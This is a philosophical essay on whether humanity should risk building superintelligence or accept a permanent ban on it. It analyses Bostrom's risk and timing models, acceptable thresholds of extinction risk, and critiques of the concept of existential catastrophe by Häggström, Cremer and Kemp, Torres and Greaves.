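Someone who thinks that a long, comfortable future on Earth is 80 per cent as good as success should therefore accept a risk of at most 20 per cent. Someone who thinks it is 1 per cent as good should accept any risk below 99 per cent. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 per cent. If building it carries that risk, the person with v = 0.8 should prefer never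 to build and the person with v = 0.01 should prefer to build, even if they agree about every fact of AI research. (Irving's figure presumably allows for some chance that nobody builds such systems, in which case the risk from building them is higher.)

Building is less attractive if it could lead to outcomes worse than extinction. Let s be the chance of success, q the chance of an outcome w times as bad as success is good, and v the value of an Earth-bound future. Building is better only if s − wq is greater than v. If s is 50 per cent, q is 5 per cent and w is 1, building is worth 0.45 times as much as certain success. If the bad outcome is ten times as bad, building is worth nothing, and even a rather poor Earth-bound future is preferable.

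These outcomes matter most where the chance of success is tiny. A project with a one-in-10³⁰ chance of success passes the test based on counting lives, since the threshold is 10⁻³⁶. But it fails if an equally extreme bad outcome is more likely than success, which is almost certainly the case. In 2013 Bostrom mentioned in a note that some states may be much worse than death, but he did not explore them. A reader of his 2026 paper on LessWrong thought they were a likely result of narrowly failing to make superintelligence safe. If it obeyed only a few powerful people, for example, everyone else might be trapped in servitude. Another reader answered that the powerful would have no economic need for servants once machines did everything better. That removes one motive for servitude, but not cruelty or the enjoyment of dominance.

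A permanent ban could also go terribly wrong if the regime enforcing it became a tyranny. Therefore, v should be an average over everything that might follow the ban, and the comfortable future under a treaty is one of the better possibilities.

### Tiny chances of enormous value

The threshold of 10⁻³⁶ follows from the assumptions, but many people will take it as a reason to doubt them. Bostrom calculated in 2013 that reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives (10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶). The arithmetic is right, but a government that applied it literally would let 99 million people die today for a change in risk that nobody could detect. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström repeats a comment from his 2016 book that he was "extremely uneasy" about the prospect of politicians using this calculation as a literal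 guide to policy.

In philosophy, fanaticism is the view that any sure good, however great, is worth less than even a tiny chance of a large enough good. Bostrom mentions that a civilisation that saved all its energy until the universe had cooled might perform 10¹²¹ operations, enough for more than 10⁹⁴ lives. If value is proportional to lives, a 10⁻⁴⁰ chance of that future is worth more than the certainty of 10⁵² lives. On this view, people would have reason to risk a superb future on almost any speculation about physics if the possible gain were large enough.

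It is also doubtful that anyone can meaningfully estimate such probabilities. Bostrom pointed out in the same paper that when an analysis gives a disaster an extremely small probability, most of the real risk may lie in the chance that the analysis is wrong. The same applies to an extremely small chance of success. The chance of a mistake in the comparison between building and never building is far greater than 10⁻³⁶, and the mistake could favour either side.

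Ignoring small probabilities is not a satisfactory answer to arguments from enormous stakes. The chance of a fatal crash on a single car journey is usually below one in a million, but someone who ignored it every time would never wear a seat belt, and over a lifetime the danger adds up. People who argue from enormous stakes can fairly ask where the cut-off should be and why. The analogy is imperfect, because humanity would decide about superintelligence once or at most a few times, so tiny chances of success could not add up over a long series of decisions.

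Another answer is to deny that value is proportional to lives. If value rose with the logarithm of their number, 10¹⁶ lives would be worth 16/52 as much as 10⁵², so v would be about 0.31 and the acceptable risk of extinction would be 69 per cent. The formula is arbitrary, but it shows how much the result depends on proportionality. Bostrom argued in 2003 that his conclusions would hold if even one significant part of what is good added up from life to life. That is correct, so anyone who wants to avoid them must deny that any significant part of value works that way. In 2013 he acknowledged that extremely small chances raise unresolved problems for theories that add up value, and he left those problems aside.

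None of these objections applies to a gamble with a 50 per cent chance of success. Someone who refuses to base decisions on tiny chances can still prefer that gamble to a permanent ban, because the chances of success and failure are both large. The objections defeat the claim that a permanent ban would be wrong no matter how dangerous superintelligence was.

### People already alive

On the total view, a century's delay matters very little, but almost everyone alive today would die before it ended. Max More had these deaths in mind when he called ordinary death a "serial extinction", and the *Transhumanist FAQ* counted about a million deaths for each week of delay. The same concern led Bostrom to remark in 2002 that a transition eighty years away might itself count as an existential disaster.

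On a person-affecting view, lives that never begin are no loss. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom argued that this view could change whether safety takes priority over speed. If nobody alive could expect to benefit from advanced technology, about six billion people would lose an average of 40 years each in a sudden extinction. He called that a huge disaster but put it in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would not take priority over everything else. However, he thought it unreasonable to give less than a 1 per cent chance that some present people would survive long enough to benefit, perhaps living for billions of years. Those people need humanity to survive and the technology to arrive before they die, so a person-affecting utilitarian has to balance safety against speed.

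Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal heart condition. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because refusing the risk doesn't make anybody safe. About 170,000 people die every day. He answers the slogan "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" by pointing out that everyone also dies if nobody builds it. wolajacy makes the same point to argue that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk. But the two losses are different, because people who die one by one, as they always have, leave children behind, while nobody comes after a population that dies all at once. The losses are equivalent only to somebody who gives no weight to what happens after everyone now alive has died.

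The simplest model in the paper compares building superintelligence now with never building it. The average person has about 40 years left without superintelligence. Bostrom assumes that, with it, medicine would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the risk that building it immediately kills everyone, building increases life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, so x can be as high as 97 per cent. This is the earlier formula with v equal to 40/1,400, or about 0.03.

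The result therefore depends on an enormous benefit. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if life also became twice as good. One reader asked why everybody should expect to get the treatment. If only a tenth of people did and the rest still had 40 years, average life expectancy after success would be 176 years, and the limit would be 77 per cent. That is still high, but nine in ten people would be taking the risk for other people's benefit.

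### How long to wait

Bostrom also asks how long existing people should wait while researchers make superintelligence safer. In his model, each year of waiting kills about 2.5 per cent of people and lowers the risk of catastrophe by a constant fraction. His solution implies launching when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), where m₀ is the present death rate (1/40), m₁ is the death rate after success (1/1,400) and r is the continuous rate at which the risk declines.

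If safety research cuts the risk that superintelligence kills everyone by 10 per cent a year, the best time to launch is when that risk has fallen to about 19 per cent. That means waiting eight months if the risk starts at 20 per cent, and just over nine years if it starts at 50 per cent. If research cuts the risk by only 1 per cent a year, launching immediately is best even at 50 per cent, because a year's wait would lower the risk by half a percentage point, while 2.5 per cent of people would die during it, half of whom would otherwise have lived to benefit. In the basic model, never launching is best only when the risk is extremely high and research hardly reduces it.

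Other assumptions favour waiting longer. With a 3 per cent annual discount on future years of life, the distant centuries after a success count for much less. If safety never improves, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97 to about 44 per cent, so at a risk of 50 per cent it is best never to build. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year, the best wait is 29 years instead of none. In that last case, making life after success twice as good makes it best to launch at once again. Bostrom says that such changes do not overturn the basic pattern of short delays. This is true when safety research is fast. If it halves the risk every year, the best wait from a starting risk of 50 per cent is between three and four years in all these versions. When research is slow, the best time to launch can be now, in a generation or never, depending on how much people value years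 in the far future.

In his more detailed models, safety research can speed up once an AI capable of becoming superintelligent exists, because researchers can then test the actual system. The best policy is often to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". People would also have less reason to hurry if ordinary medicine could slow ageing. He calculates that if the rate of age-related decline were about to fall by 90 per cent, fewer people would die during a 50-year wait than during a ten-year wait now.

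Bostrom left the impersonal version of the question for another paper. Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) had already considered it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine with at least human abilities in every area. As Bostrom summarizes the model, humanity should wait until the proportional rate of safety improvement falls to the annual risk of some other catastrophe. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and noted that selfish actors should accept a higher risk.

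The table below compares the two moral views for an initial risk of 50 per cent. The second column gives the results of maximising the life expectancy of people alive today, without discounting. The last two columns give the results of maximising the chance that humanity survives the wait and then succeeds, ignoring the tiny loss from delay. The figures in brackets are the risk at launch.

| Yearly fall in the risk | People alive today | Total view, other extinction risk 0.1% a year | Total view, other extinction risk 1 in 87,000 a year |
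|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | At once (50%) | 170 years (9%) | 605 years (0.1%) |
| 10% | 9 years (19%) | 38 years (0.9%) | 80 years (0.01%) |
| 50% | 4 years (3%) | 8 years (0.1%) | 15 years (0.002%) |

The total view supports much longer waits, but only of decades or centuries, because other dangers accumulate and further research eventually gains very little. "Never" doesn't appear in the table because the risk never stops falling. If it levelled off above 1 − v, and people knew that it had, never building would be best.

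### Objections to the timing paper

The most basic complaint is that Bostrom counts the wrong things. Jan Kulveit objected on LessWrong that existing people want more than long and pleasant lives. They also want their children to do well and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that he had considered concern for relatives, which works in both directions because people also want their elderly parents to survive. He accepted that the wish for the world not to end needed separate treatment. This is a large omission because many existing people seem to have that wish.

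Another commenter, Oliver Habryka, pointed out that earlier generations could have used the same reasoning to bet everything on a slim chance of immortality. If they had, humanity would probably have died out long ago. Superintelligence may offer a good chance rather than a slim one, but a threshold of 97 per cent allows a bet with only a 3 per cent chance of success.

Another objection starts from Bostrom's note that the risk in his model could also be the expected share of the population that dies. Suppose that a machine would certainly kill 97 per cent of people and give the survivors somewhat more than 1,400 years each. This would raise average life expectancy as much as a 97 per cent risk of killing everybody, with the same reward for success. Almost everyone would call the certain killing monstrous, yet for anyone who cares about the future it is better than the gamble, because the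 survivors could carry on the human race. Bostrom replied that the simple model shows when life expectancy rises, not whether the risk is acceptable, and that people may have egalitarian reasons to object to a lottery in which only some die. The reply is reasonable, but it means that we cannot decide whether to build the machine from the 97 per cent figure alone.

Häggström's main concern is consent, because the people who launch superintelligence would be deciding for everyone, whereas a heart patient decides for herself whether to have the operation. He thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree first, though he does not demand unanimity, which would amount to a total ban. He also accuses Bostrom of publishing the calculations most favourable to haste and postponing the rest so that he can disown the recklessness of the conclusion. Bostrom did tell his critics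 that he would not argue that this moral stance is the correct one. He regards it as one element of a more plausible view, worth analysing separately because ethics is complicated.

A reader tested how much the results depend on that separation. In Bostrom's basic model, if the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, people wait eight months and have a life expectancy of about 1,120 years. The reader supposed that they would give up 10 per cent of that life expectancy for future generations. They would then wait 11 years and still expect to live for about 1,000, and the risk of extinction at launch would fall from 19 to about 6 per cent.

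## Could a good future without superintelligence be a catastrophe?

How much risk someone should accept to avoid a permanent ban depends on v, the value of an Earth-bound future as a fraction of the value of success. If that future is comparable to extinction, v must be very low, even if everyone in it lives well. Whether v is that low depends on what makes a future good, and in particular on whether we should measure humanity's loss by the technology it never develops.

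### The case for measuring lost potential

Bostrom mainly argues that technology lets people do more of whatever they want with their resources. A technologically mature civilisation would get more out of each unit of matter and energy, and by settling space it would have vastly more of both. It could support many more lives, and probably better ones. He calls the loss of this opportunity enormous only "prima facie", presumably because the value of capabilities depends on what people do with them.

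The argument is strong for goods that grow with resources, such as years of life. But having more energy doesn't make a country's courts fairer, and settling around other stars doesn't make people's friendships closer. Someone who cares mostly about justice and personal relationships may think a modest civilisation can have nearly everything that matters.

Bostrom also has an argument that doesn't require us to know what matters. He suggests that we may be confused about value and not yet able to imagine the best outcomes. If so, keeping humanity's possibilities open has great option value, because people could choose later with better knowledge. He imagines a perfectly reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wants. Even if everybody agreed on a wish, they might pick a future that only seemed best at the time. A permanent ban on superintelligence is rather like such a wish, since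 it settles how humanity will live based on what people believe now.

Suppose a high-technology future and a modest one are equally likely to be the better choice, and that the right choice has a value of 1 and the wrong one 0.1. Committing to either now has an expected value of 0.55. Waiting until people know which is better has a value of 1 if nothing goes wrong, so waiting is the best policy as long as the risk of losing everything in the meantime is below 45 per cent.

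Option value, the value of keeping choices open, counts against a permanent ban, but it counts equally against building superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it. A failed attempt could end all choice, and a successful one might entrench the values of whoever made it. Bostrom warns that a civilisation might be doomed if it gains some capabilities before it has enough insight and coordination. Option value therefore supports a reversible delay. It supports eventually building superintelligence only if people need it to find out what is best, which Bostrom hints at when he says that humanity should aim for far greater intelligence and sounder judgement.

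He adds that we have reason to avoid something if we are unsure whether it would be bad but sure that it wouldn't be good. His example is a loss of biodiversity that affects no humans or other beings that matter morally. That reasoning doesn't apply to a ban on superintelligence, because the ban could be very good if it prevented extinction.

Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams to show that the case doesn't depend on utilitarianism. Adams proposed in 1989 that ethics should rest on people's shared commitment to humanity's future, which he described as "a vast project, or network of overlapping projects". The project includes science and philosophy, the arts, particular cultural traditions, the search for a more just and peaceful society, and people's hopes for their children and grandchildren. Adams thought we owe this project some loyalty. Bostrom infers that we have a strong reason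 to avoid an existential catastrophe, since it would end the project or drastically limit its development.

Without adding up lives, Adams's view explains very well why extinction would be terrible. Its implications for a ban on superintelligence are less clear. Science might eventually stop at the limits of human brains, which would be a real loss to a quest that Adams called potentially endless. But people could go on making their society fairer, writing music and raising children. Adams also valued continuity between the human past and future, and a sudden handover to superintelligent machines might damage that continuity more than a ban would.

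The same difficulty affects other moral views that Bostrom cites. He says we may have a duty to pass on what our ancestors left us, and that an existential catastrophe would frustrate many strong preferences. These are good reasons to prevent extinction, but they give little support to the claim that permanent stagnation is comparably serious. A contented civilisation without superintelligence would still pass on its inheritance in every generation, and most of its members would get what they want.

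### The charge of techno-utopianism

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that Bostrom's definition builds in a contested ideal. They call this ideal the techno-utopian approach and trace it to three beliefs: the total view, transhumanism, and strong longtermism, the view that the best choice is often the one with the best expected effects on the far future. They point out that the definition covers both extinction in a nuclear war and a billion years of sustainable, equal life without major technological progress. They suspect that many people would not consider these outcomes morally equivalent.

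Cremer and Kemp have fairly thin evidence about what people believe. In one survey, 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified as consequentialists, and only some of those would hold the total view. A 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association received 760 responses, 90 per cent of them from men. This suggests that the approach appeals to a narrow group, but Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows how many people in the general population would accept transhumanist premises. They also accept that an unpopular view may be true. They argue that it is risky for the study of human survival to depend on one school when philosophers disagree this much.

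Bostrom can reply that he put the two outcomes in one category but never called them equivalent. He also said that he was assuming a simplified moral theory, without trying to settle which theory is correct. That is a fair defence of his definition, but not of his further claim that stagnation is of "comparable seriousness" to extinction, which depends on the disputed theory.

In *Response to Phil Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, Haydn Belfield concedes that many criticisms of Bostrom are right but says that newer formulations, especially Toby Ord's, avoid them. Ord leaves open what humanity's potential is. He wants humanity to reduce the risks first and then hold a "Long Reflection", a patient collective discussion, to decide what to aim for.

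Cremer and Kemp object that we can't tell what threatens our potential until we know what it consists of, and that we can't avoid dystopias without judging which societies are dystopian. They also observe that Ord's book describes humanity's potential largely in terms of space settlement and enhancement. They prefer Bostrom's wording in one respect, because readers can see the values in it and reject them.

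Their objection is too strong for some dangers. We don't need to know which futures are best to see that an asteroid would be bad, because it would destroy almost every future that anyone values. Cremer and Kemp accept something like this for extinction. But their objection works well against a neutral verdict on superintelligence, because a permanent ban closes off the high-technology futures, while building superintelligence might close off all the others. Nobody can decide which choice better protects humanity's potential without deciding how much each kind of future is worth.

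They propose separating questions that the definition combines. Scientists could study what might cause human extinction, while philosophers could ask how bad extinction would be and, separately, which forms of society are good. They complain that journalists repeatedly misreport Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe as a chance of extinction.

A similar proposal from within effective altruism is to discuss extinction risks separately from stagnation risks. Nearly every moral view gives reasons to prevent extinction, whereas the case against stagnation depends heavily on how much one values additional lives. Combining the two may therefore put off people who would otherwise want to prevent extinction.

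Reporting extinction and a permanent ban separately would also make risk estimates easier to use. Suppose a policy raises the chance of extinction from 5 to 10 per cent and lowers the chance of a comfortable but permanent ban from 15 to 5 per cent. If both count as existential catastrophes, total existential risk falls from 20 to 15 per cent, so a government could truthfully announce that it had reduced existential risk, although it had doubled the chance that everyone would die. Nobody can work out the separate figures from the total, but people who consider the two outcomes equally bad can add the separate figures themselves.

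Even if permanent stagnation were separated from extinction, it would still include both a brutal world dictatorship and a free and happy society. Almost any moral theory would condemn the dictatorship. An estimate that people with different values can use would have to separate those futures too.

### Torres and the meaning of safety

Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian of ideas about human extinction and a former transhumanist, has made this criticism more pointedly. In an interview with RU Sirius for the magazine *Mindplex*, Torres said that the concept of existential risk had been tied to transhumanism from the start because its definition refers to "desirable future development." If humanity's safety is defined to include becoming posthuman, then people who don't want a posthuman future count as a danger to humanity.

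The historical claim is largely correct. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom called global security, meaning the avoidance of existential catastrophe, the "most fundamental and nonnegotiable requirement of the transhumanist project". In the 2013 paper, he no longer makes posthumanity the standard, but he still says that permanently ruling out any transformation of human biology may itself be an existential catastrophe.

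This matters because people give special weight to claims about safety. Cremer and Kemp warn that governments have often used security threats to justify emergency powers that they later abused. An official who considers stagnation a threat comparable to extinction could use the same justification against a popular movement to stop superintelligence. Bostrom's definition doesn't imply that officials should do this, but it would be harder to present such a movement as a security threat if safety meant only survival.

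Torres has also attacked the comparison between humanity and a single person, according to *Remarks about longtermism inspired by Torres*, a critical reply on the EA Forum. Torres thinks longtermists start from the sensible idea that a person should fulfil their potential and end with the dogma that nothing matters more than fulfilling humanity's. The comparison is doubtful. Someone who could have been a great violinist but spends a happy life teaching mathematics has missed something, but most people wouldn't call that life a catastrophe. If she does regret it, the loss is at least bad for her. Humanity as a whole doesn't feel regret, so its loss must either be bad for particular people or be bad without being bad for anyone.

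The reply accuses Torres of confusing longtermism with technological utopianism, but grants that early longtermists overemphasised the utopian part. Torres has since extended the attack in a paper with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents the paper, which links the pursuit of human-level AI to eugenics and to a group of ideologies that includes transhumanism. *Whose Survival* (Højme, 2019) uses Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer's critique of the Enlightenment to argue that transhumanism falls back into myth. These arguments weaken the definition only to the extent that it relies on transhumanism, and an idea's origins don't make it false.

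Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* answers that people can worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism. That is true, but it also helps Torres. If people can fear extinction without wanting to become posthuman, a definition of existential catastrophe can cover that fear without the transhumanist part.

Bostrom's best reply to Torres is that posthuman values may already be our own. He borrows the philosopher David Lewis's theory that something is a value for you if you would want to want it when perfectly acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. A person who has never heard music may not want to hear it, yet music could still be one of their values. Contented people might likewise be missing something valuable by their own standards.

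People in such a future might want posthuman life if they were perfectly acquainted with it, but this is very hard to test. To become perfectly acquainted with it, they would probably need posthuman faculties, and by then they might want it only because someone had changed them. Lewis's theory also leaves open what they would conclude, since some people might understand posthuman life perfectly and still prefer to remain human. On this theory, a contented society may still have lost something, but the theory gives no reason to think the loss is close to total.

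The critics can't simply define existential catastrophe as the extinction of *Homo sapiens*. Torres explained why in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. If our descendants evolved over millions of years into a wiser, fitter and more altruistic species, *Homo sapiens* would no longer exist, but nothing terrible would have happened. A sensible definition therefore has to specify which successors would count as a continuation of humanity. That requires a value judgement, though a much more modest one than deciding that humanity must approach the limits of technology.

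### The definition Greaves prefers

Greaves keeps the broad concept but makes its value judgement explicit. She favours defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the permanent loss of a large fraction of humanity's expected value. She measures that fraction against what would be lost if humanity immediately and painlessly went extinct.

She thinks speaking directly of expected value is less confusing than speaking of potential. Expected value also has advantages over the value humanity actually loses. Helping a stranger across the road might, through an unpredictable chain of events, lead to a world dictatorship a century later. If existential catastrophes were defined by actual losses, helping the stranger would be one, which seems odd. She also requires the event to cause the loss, not merely reveal it. If people discover that a dictatorship has been unbreakable for years,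 the catastrophe happened when the dictators took over.

She would add a permanence condition to exclude a strange case in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of people, tortures them, and dies, after which life returns to normal. The suffering could be as bad as extinction, but it doesn't resemble the dangers that worry people who study existential risk.

Suppose that without a ban there is a 60 per cent chance of success, valued at 1, and a 40 per cent chance of extinction, valued at 0, so the future has an expected value of 0.6. A permanent ban then comes as a complete surprise. For someone who values the Earth-bound future in proportion to its number of lives, the ban destroys practically all of that expected value and is therefore a catastrophe. For someone who uses the logarithm of the number of lives, v (the value of the Earth-bound future) is 0.31 and the ban destroys 48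 per cent, just under the lower of the thresholds Greaves considers reasonable. For someone who puts v at 0.8, the ban raises the expected value by a third.

These three people agree on all the facts. Under Bostrom's definition, they would also agree that the ban leads to permanent stagnation, but disagree about how bad that is. Under Greaves's definition, they disagree about whether a catastrophe has happened at all. Greaves doesn't think either definition is clearly better for discussion. But hers seems safer for a decision about superintelligence, because nobody can call the ban a catastrophe without committing to a low v.

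Her definition uses premature extinction as the standard for a very large loss, so, as she acknowledges, it picks out terrible events only if premature extinction would be terrible. Some people who hold a person-affecting view, or who give great priority to reducing suffering, deny that it would be, so they would need another standard.

### Whether the word carries the verdict

Bostrom could answer many of these critics by repeating that it is "on no account a conceptual truth" that existential catastrophes are bad. On this reading, someone can call the contented future an existential catastrophe without judging it to be bad all things considered.

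This answers the charge that the definition logically presupposes transhumanism. A critic of transhumanism can apply the test for permanent stagnation, get the same result as Bostrom, and welcome it. But Bostrom doesn't keep to this neutral usage. He introduces his categories by saying that a risk is a prospect people evaluate negatively. His rule maxipok calls every future without an existential catastrophe "OK", which implies that the contented future is not OK, since it counts as such a catastrophe.

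He also says that existential risks have at least "crushing" severity, meaning that they cause death or a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life. In a contented society without superintelligence, people die no earlier than they do now and their lives get no worse. Their quality of life is reduced only in comparison with what it might have been. By that standard, everyone who has ever lived has suffered crushing harm, because they all could have had far better lives with technology that didn't exist yet. Bostrom might accept this and reply that the society's condition is different because it never ends, but its permanence can't make a good life crushing for the person living it.

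Other writers have noticed the problem with the vocabulary. Arepo (2022), in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, criticises biases and ambiguities in the terms, and Convergence Analysis asks whether an existential catastrophe has to look catastrophic. Technical terms often depart from ordinary speech without doing any harm. In physics, someone who holds a heavy suitcase motionless does no work on it, and no one takes this to mean that holding it is effortless. "Existential catastrophe" can mislead more easily because people also use the term to argue about what society should do.

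We can test how much the case for taking the risk depends on the word "catastrophe" by replacing it. "Humanity should risk extinction to avoid an existential catastrophe" sounds like a choice between two disasters. "Humanity should risk extinction to avoid never reaching technological maturity" makes one ask why. Someone persuaded only by the first version was probably responding to the word "catastrophe". A good argument for taking the risk should still work after the change of wording, and the argument from the number of possible lives does.

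### A society that votes every century

In one hypothetical case, a billion people live well under fair institutions and are content. Machine superintelligence is illegal. Every hundred years, after a long and open debate, everyone votes on whether to lift the ban, which requires only a simple majority. Building superintelligence would take several decades after the ban was lifted, so the society can't claim to be technologically mature on the grounds that it could build superintelligence quickly. The voters keep the ban every time, until the Earth becomes uninhabitable.

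That would take ten million votes over a billion years. For the ban to have an even chance of lasting through all of them, the chance of losing each vote would have to be about one in 14 million, so a real society like this would almost certainly lift its ban at some point. The case is still useful because only the choices of free people keep this ban in place.

On the total view, the society's history is a disaster. It contains 10¹⁶ lives when it might have contained 10⁵², and the happiness of the people who did live hardly affects the comparison. Yet the same view could approve of many of the individual votes to wait. Another century of delay loses about a ten-millionth of a billion-year future, so waiting is right whenever the benefit of another century of safety research outweighs that loss and the other risks of waiting. Once research stops helping, every vote to wait is a mistake, usually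 a small one, but the losses from repeated delays add up to nearly everything the society could have had.

A person-affecting view counts what each generation gives up and ignores the lives that never begin. It doesn't always favour the ban. On Bostrom's 2026 assumptions, people have about 40 years left without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it. Each person would then lose 40 years to sudden extinction, but 1,360 if they turned down a superintelligence that was certain to be safe. For the people alive at the time, refusing it could therefore be a far greater loss than extinction, however contented they were. The loss would be much smaller if the society had already ended ageing without superintelligence.

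It is somewhat unclear who would receive those extra years. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, accept that a sufficiently radical enhancement might turn someone into a different person, which could be bad for the person who existed before. They compare enhancement to growing up, which changes children profoundly without harming them. The comparison works for moderate enhancements but is less convincing for changes much larger than growing up.

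Someone might instead think that value has diminishing returns, so that each further life adds less than the one before. Suppose that value approaches a ceiling and that N lives achieve N/(N + 10¹⁵) of it, so 10¹⁵ lives are enough to get halfway. The voting society, with 10¹⁶ lives, then achieves 91 per cent of the possible value. Its people would be right to refuse a superintelligence with more than a 9 per cent risk of causing extinction, and their future would be very good, though slightly short of the best possible.

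This view has the awkward consequence that a happy child born today is worth less because so many people lived in ancient Egypt. Diminishing returns more plausibly apply to particular goods, such as symphonies in a familiar style. But posthuman life might contain kinds of experience that no human has ever had, so a defender of superintelligence could accept diminishing returns and still argue that the society is missing something of great value.

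People who hold a democratic view judge a decision by who makes it and how. Bostrom suggests that those who want informed public deliberation to settle policy would support reducing existential risk, since a majority would probably favour it after reflection. In the voting society, a majority has reflected and favours the ban. Each generation decides for itself, which removes the objection that a permanent treaty binds people who never agreed to it. Cremer and Kemp, who want people to decide collectively which risks to take, should find little to criticise in the procedure.

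The democratic view has difficulties with people who are outvoted or have no vote. If 49 per cent want superintelligence because they are dying, the majority is refusing them a possible cure and owes them a better reason than its own contentment. People who would exist only if the ban ended have no vote. Bostrom's suggestion doesn't rely on counting them, and counting them would be strange, because 10⁵² possible people would outvote a billion actual ones on every question. It would also amount to adopting the total view.

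Bostrom's argument from option value is more favourable to this society than his classification is, because its people keep their choice open for as long as they last. In a note, he even says that humanity should ideally be able to end its own existence painlessly, in the unlikely event that it decided after long and careful deliberation that this would be best. If careful deliberation could justify ending humanity, it could surely justify a modest way of life. He adds that people would first need enough wisdom to avoid deciding wrongly, and he might say that the voters can't acquire such wisdom without becoming more intelligent. That would be a reason for them to improve their judgement, but not necessarily by building a superintelligent machine.

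### Status quo bias and the reversal test

The voters might be keeping the ban only because they are used to it. Bostrom and Ord define status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the existing state of affairs. They cite a study of two groups of electricity customers in California, one with much more reliable service than the other. Each group chose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60 per cent of the customers with reliable service preferred what they had, and so did 58 per cent of those with unreliable service. In each group, only about 6 per cent chose the other group's combination.

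Bostrom and Ord propose the reversal test to detect this bias. If people object to both increasing and decreasing something, they should explain why the present level is better than the levels on either side. Most levels aren't better than those around them, so it would be a coincidence if the present one were. Bostrom and Ord apply the test to human intelligence. Many people object to raising it by safe genetic engineering, but hardly anybody wants to lower it.

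The voters would probably also refuse to give up some of the AI they already have, so they have to explain why the best level of machine intelligence is just below superintelligence. A good explanation is that the benefits of AI may rise steadily with its capabilities, while the risk of extinction jumps once machines can outwit everyone. The best level could easily be just below that jump, since giving up existing AI would deprive the voters of useful medicine without making them much safer, and building superintelligence might kill them.

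Bostrom and Ord consider this kind of answer and find it weak in the case of human intelligence. They point out that uncertainty also includes unexpected benefits. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, our distant ancestors, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans. The tribe could not have foreseen literature or science. But Bostrom and Ord assume that the enhancement is medically safe, and they accept that risk can justify the status quo when the expected losses are greater than the expected gains, which many people who want to ban superintelligence believe is true of superintelligence.

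The test is more revealing if we remove the danger. Suppose the voters receive convincing proof that a particular superintelligence would be safe and would obey their decisions, and they still refuse it. Another society has had the same machine for five hundred years and votes every century to keep it. If the two societies are otherwise alike and each thinks its own arrangement is better overall, at least one of them is wrong, probably because of status quo bias.

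Even then, the test might not show that the voters are biased. Bostrom and Ord concede that it is less conclusive for very large changes, because the best level may lie between the present one and the proposed one. People who reject superintelligence might, for example, welcome a somewhat better medical AI. They may also be attached to running their own affairs. Bostrom and Ord allow that an attachment to what one has may not be irrational, though it doesn't prove that the existing arrangement is better. Clarke (2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord overlooked a way for defenders of the status quo to meet the burden of proof, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they thought.

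The reversal test could at most show that the voters would be better off with a safe superintelligence. It compares only the direction of changes, not their size, so a society could fail the test badly and still have most of what makes a future good.

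## Which options early AI strategy set aside

Early writers on AI strategy hardly discussed ways of holding superintelligence back without giving it up forever, such as the policy of the society that votes every century. Most of them asked whether humanity should give it up, concluded that it couldn't or shouldn't, and moved on to how to build it safely.

People have at least seven options. They could build superintelligence as fast as they can, or change the order in which technologies arrive so that protective ones come first. They could give up particular designs, as Kurzweil proposed for nanotechnology. They could pause all work on superintelligence for a fixed time, or prohibit it until researchers meet some condition, such as proving a design safe. They could also give up superintelligence forever, or freeze all technological development. Only the last two are meant to be permanent,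 and only the freeze clearly fits Bostrom's definition of permanent stagnation.

### Bostrom's advice in 2002

Bostrom ended his 2002 paper with policy recommendations. He thought it was probably impossible to stop people from developing a feasible technology with large commercial potential if it needed no rare materials or large factories, and if the world had many independent powers and fairly little surveillance. Some bans can work even if a few people break them. The ozone layer can still recover if a few factories go on making chemicals that damage it. But a single release of self-replicating nanomachines might destroy the biosphere, so a ban on those would have to prevent every violation.

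Bostrom thought people had more influence over how fast technologies arrive, and in what order, than over whether they arrive at all. His strategy of differential technological development would slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. In biotechnology, for example, he wanted more research on vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and he wanted to delay biological weapons as long as possible. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* begins with an early example of the idea: the Mohists, a Chinese school of the Warring States era, tried to make aggressive war impractical by spreading knowledge of defensive warfare.

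Bostrom put superintelligence among the technologies to speed up because, as the *Transhumanist FAQ* also argued, it could help with the other dangers. He acknowledged its own dangers but wrote that we would have to face them "at some point no matter what". He thought developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. The main exception was that nanotechnology might need to come first if copying human minds onto computers were the better route to superintelligence, since nanotechnology would make that much easier.

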